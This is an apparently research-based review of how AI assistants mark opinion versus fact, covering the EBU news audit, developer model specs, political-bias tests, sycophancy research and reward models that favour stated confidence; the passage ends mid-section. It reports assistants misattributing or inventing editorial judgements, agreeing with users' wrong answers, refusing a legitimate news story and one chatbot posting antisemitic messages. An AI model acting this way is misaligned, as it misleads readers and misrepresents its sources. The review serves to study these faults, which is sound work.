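The test used 30 core questions drawn from audiences' real searches, such as "What does NATO do?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" None was designed to trick the assistants. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat for each question. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for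 the test.

In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions, along with 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters added. They did not know which assistant had written an answer. They rated each one on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer is clear about what is opinion and what is fact
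- *editorialization*, meaning words that imply a point of view and are not in the cited source
- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough information and enough perspectives

A problem counted as "significant" if it could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading a reader, and as "some issues" if it was smaller. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the core answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Problems with opinion and editorialization were the least common, at 6% each.

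The percentages below come from the EBU's published counts for each assistant. The editorialization percentages cover only the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's own content.

| Assistant | Opinion and fact: significant | Opinion and fact: some | Editorialization: significant | Editorialization: some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8% | 19% | 4% | 14% |
| Copilot | 6% | 15% | 3% | 10% |
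| Gemini | 6% | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 18% | 7% | 14% |

Counting both levels of severity, 24% of answers blurred opinion and fact. That figure probably understates how often the assistants mishandled opinions, because many answers didn't need to contain any. The core questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" If only half of the answers contained an opinion, the rate of significant problems among those would be about 13%, compared with 6% across all answers. The journalists rated whole answers and did not count the opinions in them, so nobody can calculate the true rate from these data.

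### What went wrong with opinions

Some answers repeated opinions without saying whose they were. When the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked Copilot what NATO does, it answered that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Copilot took this opinion from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra but didn't attribute it to him.

In other cases, the assistant left out the source of a disputed factual claim. Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. The evaluator objected that this was the White House's explanation and that several economists had refuted it. Evidence can settle whether two tariff rates match, so Copilot should have included an evidential marker, such as "according to the White House", and preferably noted that economists disagree.

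Some answers also attributed claims to the wrong source. Gemini, asked about Orbán, wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argue that his reforms have undermined democratic institutions. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had reported the criticism but not made it. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of forest fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

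These faults need different remedies. Training a model to write "critics argue" more often could fix the answer about NATO but not the one about SVT, which already has the phrase. A researcher counting opinion markers would score that sentence as a success. Gemini's answer about Orbán also referred to a "slave law" in quotation marks, without showing who called it that. Readers can see that the words are someone else's, but they can't judge the description without knowing whose it is.

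Editorialization is harder to identify, because the assistant adds the judgement itself. Perplexity told ZDF that Trump had calculated tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", which neither of the cited ZDF articles said. ChatGPT called the methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. It ended an answer for Radio France with a summary that called the figures behind the tariffs "exaggerated". The summary had no citation, but almost all the sources above it were Radio France's, so a reader could easily attribute the judgement to the broadcaster.

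Some cases are less clear. The German broadcaster ARD objected to a Gemini answer on climate change for saying that it is "crucial" to limit the rise in temperatures and that slowing climate change requires a rapid cut in emissions to zero. "Crucial" expresses a value, although a widely shared one. The statement about emissions is largely a claim about what would slow warming, which a scientist could check. The Dutch broadcaster NOS also objected when ChatGPT described "positive developments" in an answer about climate change, because people disagree about which measures are adequate enough to count as progress. But the question, "Is climate change getting better?", already called for an evaluation. NOS noticed that several assistants adopted the slant of the question. To avoid that, an assistant would have had to say what it was counting as better, such as falling emissions or slower warming.

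### Confidence without a score

The EBU devotes a chapter to over-confidence, although this was not one of the five criteria. The chapter gives examples and journalists' comments but doesn't measure how often assistants sounded too sure.

The closest available measure is the number of refusals. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 core and local questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier round run by the BBC alone. Refusals recorded by the BBC fell from 13 to one, and 12 of the original 13 came from Gemini, so much of that fall reflects a change in one product. The EBU also cites a larger change in tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, where chatbots' rate of non-response fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. NewsGuard linked the fall to the introduction of web search, which gives a chatbot something to say about almost any question.

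Fewer refusals are not a fault in themselves, because a refusal can withhold legitimate news. Copilot, for example, refused to discuss the Frosta case, a major Norwegian news story about a doctor accused of abusing patients. The journalists worried instead that assistants answered without indicating what was unknown. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini gave an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

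AI assistants' answers about the Myanmar earthquake show that a hedge can still mislead readers. The US Geological Survey had estimated a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini wrote that the agency had initially estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE wanted the answer to include the probability, because "could" doesn't indicate how likely that was. Perplexity reported the range and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". This wrongly suggested that the range was a count awaiting confirmation, when it was a forecast that the agency's model produced just after the earthquake.

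An evidential marker such as "according to" can also make a claim sound more certain than the evidence supports. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, but still cited the site as its source, answering that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not.

Several of the examples of over-confidence are really unmarked opinions. ChatGPT wrote in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". That sentence needed an opinion marker, such as "some analysts see", more than a hedge. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes another reply, that Trump was "not only starting a trade war" but had already escalated it, as both highly opinionated and more certain than the facts warrant. (The toolkit attributes this reply to Perplexity,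 but the audit it accompanies attributes it to ChatGPT.) These journalists heard unmarked opinion as excessive certainty. Readers may too, which would make it hard to measure the two signals separately by asking people how confident an answer sounds.

### How much depends on the judges

The four assistants had similar rates of significant opinion problems, between 6% and 8% of answers. The journalists' ratings varied far more from one broadcaster to another. Across the EBU's 23 groups of answers, divided by broadcaster and language, the rate ranged from 1% to 17%, although all the groups had used the same core questions.

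With about 120 answers in each group, that means roughly one flagged answer at one end and 20 at the other. If the true rate were 6.5% everywhere, chance would rarely take any group much above 12%. Some of the difference could be real, since assistants may handle some languages worse or find poorer sources in them. The EBU also thinks some broadcasters probably applied the scale more strictly than others, despite shared definitions and worked examples.

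The journalists seem to have found opinion harder to judge than accuracy. They answered "don't know" 4.5% of the time on the opinion question and 1.5% of the time on accuracy. In the study by Imamovic and colleagues, trained students agreed poorly about which sentences were evaluative, and professional experience may not remove that problem. The EBU doesn't report a score for agreement between the journalists. Project teams rechecked every problem rated significant, which would have removed some false alarms but couldn't find opinions that an evaluator had missed.

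The broadcasters also had a stake in the result. Their reputation suffers when an assistant attributes to them an opinion they didn't express, and the editorialization criterion covers only judgements that a reader might blame on them. An equally slanted answer that cited nobody, or cited another outlet, would not have counted under that criterion. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between products but couldn't make the judges neutral about AI assistants as a group.

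### From the first round to 2026

The BBC ran the first round alone, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing the results in February 2025. More than half of the answers had significant problems. DW, the German international broadcaster, reports that almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Because the BBC took part in both rounds, the EBU could compare the BBC's results directly, using 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second.

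| Significant problem, BBC answers only | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

Problems with opinion fell the most in relative terms, from about 43 answers to about seven. Editorialization fell too, and Copilot and Gemini improved the most on both. The EBU also had the impression, though it gives no count, that fewer answers ended with an opinionated conclusion.

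The improvement is too large to be chance, but other things changed besides the assistants. The second set of questions was different and covered fewer developing stories. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. The model behind ChatGPT was called GPT-4o both times, although a company can update a model without renaming it. Still, the results suggest that developers can reduce unmarked opinion within months, even if only by changing an assistant's instructions.

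The EBU's press release on the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), mentions plans to seek "options for continuing the research on a rolling basis". In July 2026, the EBU was still campaigning on the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

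Other organisations ran tests in 2026, but none of their tests replaces the audit's figures on opinion. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The test measured accuracy, so a chatbot could pass it while presenting its own opinions as facts.

The closest successor is a benchmark from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One of the benchmark's five criteria, transparency, covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and distinguishes fact from opinion, and also whether it cites good sources and admits its limits. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and several models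 stated rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The chatbots also cited sources inconsistently.

A combined score for transparency can't show whether a model labels its opinions, since good citations could make up for missing labels. But repeating the test daily is an advantage over the broadcasters' audit. If a model calls a policy "controversial" one day and "flawed" the next, a single round of testing would catch only one of those descriptions.

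### What a good answer needs

The EBU's toolkit lists four parts of a good answer to a news question: accuracy, context, a clear distinction between opinion and fact, and sourcing. It treats certainty and opinion as separate requirements. As part of context, an assistant should convey as much certainty as the evidence warrants. To separate opinion from fact, the assistant should signpost each opinion, attribute it to the right person or organisation and describe it accurately.

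Copilot's answers would need only small changes to meet these requirements:

- "Alexandr Vondra, a Czech politician, says that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history."
- "The White House says the tariffs match those of its trading partners, but several economists dispute this."

The sentence about tariffs also reports that economists disagree, because the EBU warns against leaving out important viewpoints and against implying a false balance or consensus. If nearly all economists reject the White House's account, even "several economists dispute this" may understate the case against it, since attribution shows who holds each view but not how much support it has.

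The toolkit is more permissive about an assistant's own opinions than the newsroom rule is about reporters' opinions. An assistant may add its own view if it clearly labels it and keeps it separate from material attributed to others. It could therefore write "My assessment is that the line was a good investment", as long as readers wouldn't mistake this for the verdict of a newspaper cited in the sentence before. Developers have separate rules on whether a model should volunteer such views.

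The toolkit is a checklist for people and lacks the numbers that a training objective needs. It has no scale for choosing between "likely" and "possibly", and no rule for how widely a statement must be disputed before a writer has to attribute it to a named source. A developer could ask a judge model to apply the checklist, but would first have to answer those questions, and the broadcasters' ratings suggest that experienced journalists answer them differently.

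### Why the audit can't single out preference training

The broadcasters tested finished products that each combined a tuned model, a search engine and the maker's hidden instructions. Any of these three parts could put an unmarked opinion into an answer. Gemini's answer to DW described Nvidia's graphics cards as the "leading choice for gamers", and half of its sources were Nvidia's own pages. Copilot's answer described the 2026 World Cup as a "historic event", and its only source was FIFA. In both cases the assistant may have copied promotional language from its search results, which a base model could do just as easily.

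The test prompts may have caused some of the false attributions. 54% of Gemini's answers named an organisation as their source without linking to the relevant content, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. The EBU suspects that when a prompt asked for a broadcaster's sources, Gemini merely said it was using them. That would also worsen Gemini's editorialization results, because a slanted sentence counted against an assistant on that measure only if the answer used or claimed to use the broadcaster's content. Without the request, Gemini might have produced the same opinions but attributed fewer of them to broadcasters.

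The EBU cites the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and evaluation reward guessing to explain why assistants rarely admit doubt. The audit did not test that explanation. The argument is also about questions with right answers, so it does not explain why a model would state Vondra's opinion about NATO without attributing it to him.

Preference training could lead models to drop attributions if raters favour shorter or more direct sentences, and the broadcasters' examples could be used to test this. Of the 176 answers with significant opinion problems, 107 involved the broadcaster's own content, so there was an original article to compare. Researchers could mark every attributed opinion in such articles, have the base, supervised and preference-trained checkpoints of an open model summarise them without web search, and count how often attributions such as "Vondra says" remain at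 each stage. This would avoid the argument over which sentences are opinions, because the journalist has already attributed them.

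## How models handle opinions of their own and contested questions

The broadcasters' toolkit lets an assistant give its own opinion if it labels it as opinion. The companies that make the assistants are mostly stricter, asking models not to share their views on contested questions.

### What developers ask for

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, sets different defaults for different kinds of question (OpenAI, 2025). On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the best evidence. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should normally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On matters of taste, it can simply chat. The verdict on the tram line is part fact and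 part value, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

According to one sentence in the Spec, a model asked for an opinion should frame its answer as inherently subjective rather than express uncertainty, so it should write "in my view" rather than "probably". But OpenAI also recommends "I think" and "I believe" for a guess that may well be wrong, and people often use both phrases to give opinions. A model that followed both pieces of guidance strictly would have to use "I think" only for doubt and find other wording for its views.

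OpenAI illustrates the rules with acceptable and unacceptable answers. In one unacceptable answer, a model asked whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder replies that adoption is "often considered the better choice". This looks like an attribution but names nobody, so the verdict is the model's own. Another unacceptable answer says that jirgas, the councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan, "should likely be supplanted by modern courts". Here "likely" makes a value judgement sound like a forecast. OpenAI faults the first answer for moralising and the second for being judgmental, but doesn't mention that neither is marked as an opinion.

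Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default. If a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, OpenAI's rules require the model to argue that side as its own, without marking the opinion as assigned. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

For doubt about facts, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The honesty rubric derived from UltraFeedback has the same order. With that rubric's equal steps of one point, a general hedge never scores higher than both alternatives. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the result depends on them. Suppose the first four outcomes are worth 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, but a confident wrong answer loses 5. If p is the chance of being right, hedging beats confidence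 when

4p + 2(1 − p) > 5p − 5(1 − p),

which simplifies to p < 87.5%. Hedging beats silence when 4p + 2(1 − p) > 3, or p > 50%. A hedge is now the best choice for every answer between 50% and 87.5%. OpenAI also tells models to take account of the harm a wrong answer could do, which has the same effect as lowering the last score when the stakes are high.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

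*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. On divisive political and social questions, Anthropic asks for professional reticence, like that of a judge or civil servant who serves people of every party. By default, Claude shouldn't volunteer its opinions. If asked, it may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so.

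The two companies' models can therefore both withhold an opinion but differ in whether they say they have one. One reply that OpenAI considers acceptable for a question about affirmative action begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Under Anthropic's rule, a model could reply "I have a view, but I'd rather not share it", and the user would at least know that the rest of the answer may lean one way.

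Google's guidelines for its Gemini app also call for several points of view on divisive topics, unless the user requests a particular one. xAI has published the hidden instructions for its chatbot, Grok. For a few days in July 2025, they included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Requiring substantiation makes sense for factual claims, but it doesn't help with claims that evidence can't settle.

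### How written rules enter training

A published rule changes a model only if it affects what training rewards. The simplest way is to give the rule to the people who write or judge answers. The model then never needs to see the rule, because it learns only from their choices. OpenAI intended the first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, partly as guidance for researchers and data labellers working on RLHF. The draft survives in a copy titled *Large Language Model Spec*. *Introducing the Model Spec* shows that its defaults already included an objective point of view and expressing uncertainty.

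Developers can also have a model judge answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model reads a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better, and those choices train the reward model. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* compared OpenAI's 2024 defaults to such principles and highlighted the company's plan to explore whether models could learn directly from the Model Spec.

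*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. An answer that gives a political opinion would break that rule whether it labels the opinion clearly or presents it as fact. Training on this trait should make political opinions rarer, but it gives the model no practice in labeling them as opinions.

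A model that judges answers by written rules may still be influenced by raters' preferences. In a project on public input, OpenAI asked participants to rank four answers to each prompt by their own preferences, then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. OpenAI cautions that this model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If earlier raters disliked hedges, a model trained on their choices might interpret "express uncertainty when appropriate" narrowly.

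User feedback can push models in yet another direction. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters prefer plain statements. The notes don't show how much either habit changed, or whether the update also removed useful caveats.

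Outside researchers have checked how well models follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit that turns each published rule into test prompts and has the developers' own models judge the answers. It covered more than 100 rules and 16 models from six developers, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 Spec and says it is exploring new training methods.

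### The developers' political tests

OpenAI described its main test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). Researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from charged liberal wording to charged conservative wording. A model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
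- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions pulled answers away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. One of the most common forms of bias was the model expressing political opinions as its own. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That figure is small partly because few conversations are about politics, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles political questions.

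Anthropic's test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair has one request from the left and one from the right, such as a request to argue for a policy and a request to argue against it. A Claude model judges whether the tested model answers both with the same depth, quality and willingness to help. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

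Differences of a few points between the top-scoring models mean little, since judges disagree at least that often. As judges, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human judges agreed with one another on 85%. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers can repeat the test with their own judges.

A second score in the same test measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. The models differed much more on this score. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although the two were almost equally even-handed. A model can be perfectly even-handed and still give each of two users a one-sided essay, and neither user will see the other's.

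For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Readers, including Democrats, saw most models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and readers saw less slant. The study measured perceived slant, so an unqualified opinion would have counted as neutral if readers considered it centrist.

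### Verdicts worded as facts

Only a small part of what people ask chatbots to judge is political. Many users want a verdict on a quarrel with a partner or colleague. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 such disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to decide who was at fault and explain why in a paragraph. They then changed how each story was told while keeping the conflict the same, and asked again.

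Each explanation also has a wording score, which is the number of boosters (such as "clearly" and "obviously") minus the number of hedges (such as "seems" and "perhaps") per 100 words.

| Change to the story | Verdicts that changed | Change in boosters minus hedges per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as the weather | 7.5% | −0.025 to 0 |
| Added cues that favour or blame the narrator | 10.8% | −0.046 to +0.031 |
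| Retold as a neutral first-person account | 21.3% | +0.048 |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% | +0.082 |

When the researchers simply repeated the original question, the models contradicted themselves about 8% of the time. Trivial edits changed their verdicts no more often than that, but retelling the story changed them more often. The models' explanations were also slightly more assertive for the retold versions than for any others, whereas a careful adviser would sound less sure if a verdict depended on who told the story.

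A rise of 0.082 per 100 words is one extra booster, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words, which no reader would notice. The more useful finding is that readers could hardly tell from the wording that the verdict was fragile.

In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. The researchers then replaced only that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four blamed him. Claude described him as "paternalistic" and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

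The test encouraged firm verdicts because the models had to choose from a fixed list. When they received the story without instructions, they gave no verdict on 21% of the unaltered disputes, and the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Most answers offered support and practical advice, and often softened any judgement they made. A chatbot's readiness to state a moral verdict as fact therefore depends heavily on how someone asks.

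The score for boosters and hedges misses the same thing that the two developers' tests miss. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a politically contested question about the tram line.

| Answer | OpenAI's score for personal political expression | Anthropic's score for even-handedness | Boosters minus hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line was a good investment." | Counts as a fault | Depends on the answer to the opposite request | 0 |
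| "In my view, the line was a good investment." | Counts as a fault | Depends on the answer to the opposite request | 0 |
| "Supporters point to its passengers, critics to the shops that closed." | No fault | Depends on the answer to the opposite request | 0 |

None of the three measures distinguishes labelled opinions from unlabelled ones. OpenAI's test comes closest, because it detects that the model has expressed an opinion. Very little research measures opinion marking directly. No study described in this section counts how often a model labels its own verdicts or compares the rate before and after preference training.

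Some evidence suggests that a reward model can score value judgements as if they were facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using datasets of everyday and scientific facts. They then used the models to score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. The models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher, and the gap was wider in larger models. It was widest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and narrowest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

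Many of these statements were about what governments ought to do, so they couldn't properly be scored for truth, but the reward models scored them anyway. A chatbot trained to raise such a score could learn to favour one side's opinions as a side effect of learning to be accurate. The lean remained after the researchers removed political material from the training data, and they couldn't establish its cause. It may come from the base models or from the way the paired statements were written. On climate, some left-leaning statements may also contain more accurate factual claims, which would justify part of the gap.

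### Facts worded as opinions

The opposite error is to present a settled fact as open to debate. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested models with false statements embedded in ordinary requests, such as a student preparing for an exam asking for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asking for academic papers about it. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in five languages. Another model labelled each phrase that rejected or endorsed the false statement, and native speakers checked a sample of the labels.

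The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers. Typically, fewer than half of those answers contained an explicit rejection such as "is false". The rest used indirect phrases, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" or, in Chinese, "highly controversial". Calling a false statement controversial treats it as a matter of opinion. In 29.4% of all answers, the model mixed its objection with praise or agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its answers. Answers averaged 47 lines, and the objection took up only two or three of them.

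The researchers then asked 300 people to rate the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's answer. Among English and German speakers, only answers that explicitly rejected the statement reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, people judged the statement inaccurate in fewer than half of the final ratings.

| Type of answer | English speakers who ended up rating the statement inaccurate | German speakers |
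|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Indirect objection only | 28.7% | 28.6% |

Chinese speakers responded differently. Their ratings changed significantly only in response to answers that began with agreement and then objected indirectly. They also had more formal education than the other participants, so the difference may not be due to language.

The "indirect" category also includes ordinary hedges and suggestions of a better alternative, so these figures don't measure how often models treat facts as opinions. The figures also come from requests that didn't ask whether the statement was true, and models objected more readily when asked. Starting the answer with "Wait a minute" raised some models' rate of pushback in English to the level for direct questions, though it also caused some objections to true statements.

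Models can also confuse questions about what someone believes with questions about facts. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. If someone says "I believe the line opened in 2019. Do I believe the line opened in 2019?", the answer is yes, whatever the true date. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the false claim instead of answering whether the user believed it.

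Newer models answered 95% of questions correctly when a third person held the false belief, but only 62.6% when the user did. They can therefore recognize that someone believes a false claim, but often fail when that person is the user. The questions are artificial, and in conversation users usually welcome a quick correction. Still, an attribution such as "critics say the line ruined local shops" requires the same skill, because it can be accurate even if the critics are wrong.

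A user's opinion can also change the model's answer to a factual question. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looks inside three small models to see how this happens. It uses science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

Researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They then copied the output of individual *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If the model moved back towards its original answer, that head had helped change the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one group of heads detected which answer the user preferred, and a different group, several layers later, retrieved the answer itself. Copying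 the outputs of just four of the early heads cut the share of answers that followed the user's mistake from 100% to 13.5%.

The researchers then compared this model with its base version. The table gives the average effect of the ten strongest heads of each kind, on a scale where 1 would restore the original answer completely.

| Heads | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the user's stated answer | 0.051 | 0.116 |
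| Retrieve the answer | About 0.12 | About 0.12 |

Post-training seems to have amplified the components that carry the user's opinion while leaving answer retrieval almost unchanged. The doubling is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the ten heads that were strongest in the tuned model, which favours heads that scored high there by chance. A line fitted through all the early heads suggests an increase of about a third.

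The comparison also covers only one pair of models and includes every stage of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user, which Sharma and colleagues documented, is one plausible cause of the difference. Because "I" has no settled referent for a base model, this part of the study presented the wrong answer as a bare assertion, "The answer is (B)". The result therefore shows only that tuning made the model more responsive to a claim in the prompt, whether or not the claim reads as an opinion.

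### Should a model have views?

In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic argued that models should be open about their opinions. It considered training Claude to adopt the user's views, take the middle position or claim no opinions at all, and rejected all three. Training leaves a model with leanings whether or not anyone intends it, so Anthropic preferred a model that was honest about them. A user who knows that a chatbot leans towards building tram lines can allow for that when reading its summary of the evidence. Under the 2026 constitution, Claude may still admit to having a view but should be much more reserved about what that view is.

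OpenAI argues for neutrality on the grounds that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and that an assistant's role is to help humanity, "not to shape it". A model's reach strengthens this argument, because it can give the same opinion to millions of people in private, whereas a columnist's opinion competes with other columnists'. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own idea of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

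Experiments support the worry about influence, at least for unlabelled opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. Its suggestions changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. The assistant never announced a view, so the experiment didn't test whether a label would have protected the writers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

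Others argue that neutrality is itself a stance. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that every choice of data, wording and emphasis favours someone, though they think developers can and should try to approximate neutrality. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" that favours the status quo. The exceptions for slavery and genocide also require OpenAI to decide which moral questions are settled. Nearly everyone would agree about those two, but people disagree about which others to include.

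Defenders of neutrality can reply that an imperfect standard is still useful. A judge who can't be perfectly impartial can still hear both sides, and in the developers' tests, models have differed widely in how evenly they treat opposing requests. The objection has more force against answers that look neutral because they give each side a paragraph. Equal space misleads the reader when one side has much better evidence, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to avoid giving it in such cases.

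The research on moral verdicts also creates a difficulty for having models state their opinions openly. "In my view" suggests a settled opinion that the speaker would repeat tomorrow. A verdict that changes in a quarter of cases when the story is retold is hardly settled. It may also be little more than an exaggeration of what most raters preferred, since training can turn a 60–40 split into near-unanimity. Labeling the verdict as an opinion would correctly mark it as an evaluation, but could give readers the false impression that somebody had weighed the matter.

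User ratings don't settle the dispute, because the PRISM raters marked down both definitive opinions and refusals to give one. A model can take a position between the two by making its verdict conditional: "If shorter journeys matter most to you, the line was worth building. If you put the shops on the route first, it probably wasn't." This answer reaches a conclusion without choosing the reader's values. The "probably" fits because, once the reader has chosen a standard, whether the line met it is partly a question of fact. But the model still chooses which standards to mention, and this answer doesn't help a reader who cares most about the cost to taxpayers.

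## Experiments that reward calibrated language

To test whether rewards change how a model signals certainty, researchers can train the same model twice on the same prompts and change only what earns reward. This is a stronger test than comparing a base model with its tuned version. Several teams have run experiments close to this ideal, almost always on certainty about facts. Their results are the best evidence that rewards can both cause and reduce overconfidence.

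### Reward models that score high confidence higher

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, started with the reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each answer. In a prompt, they explained that the number was the model's confidence in its answer on a scale from 0 to 10. They chose the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

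A good reward model should favor high stated confidence on better answers and low stated confidence on worse ones. When two versions of an answer differed only in the confidence number, ArmoRM, an open reward model, favored the higher number in 97% of comparisons on better answers and 87% on worse ones. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, a DPO-trained model that can also score answers, which favored the higher number about 60% of the time on both.

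Such lines are rare in reward models' training data, so this could be a quirk of unfamiliar text. It still matters if a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot that states its confidence. Leng and colleagues tested such training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLHF, and tried two corrections.

The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model:

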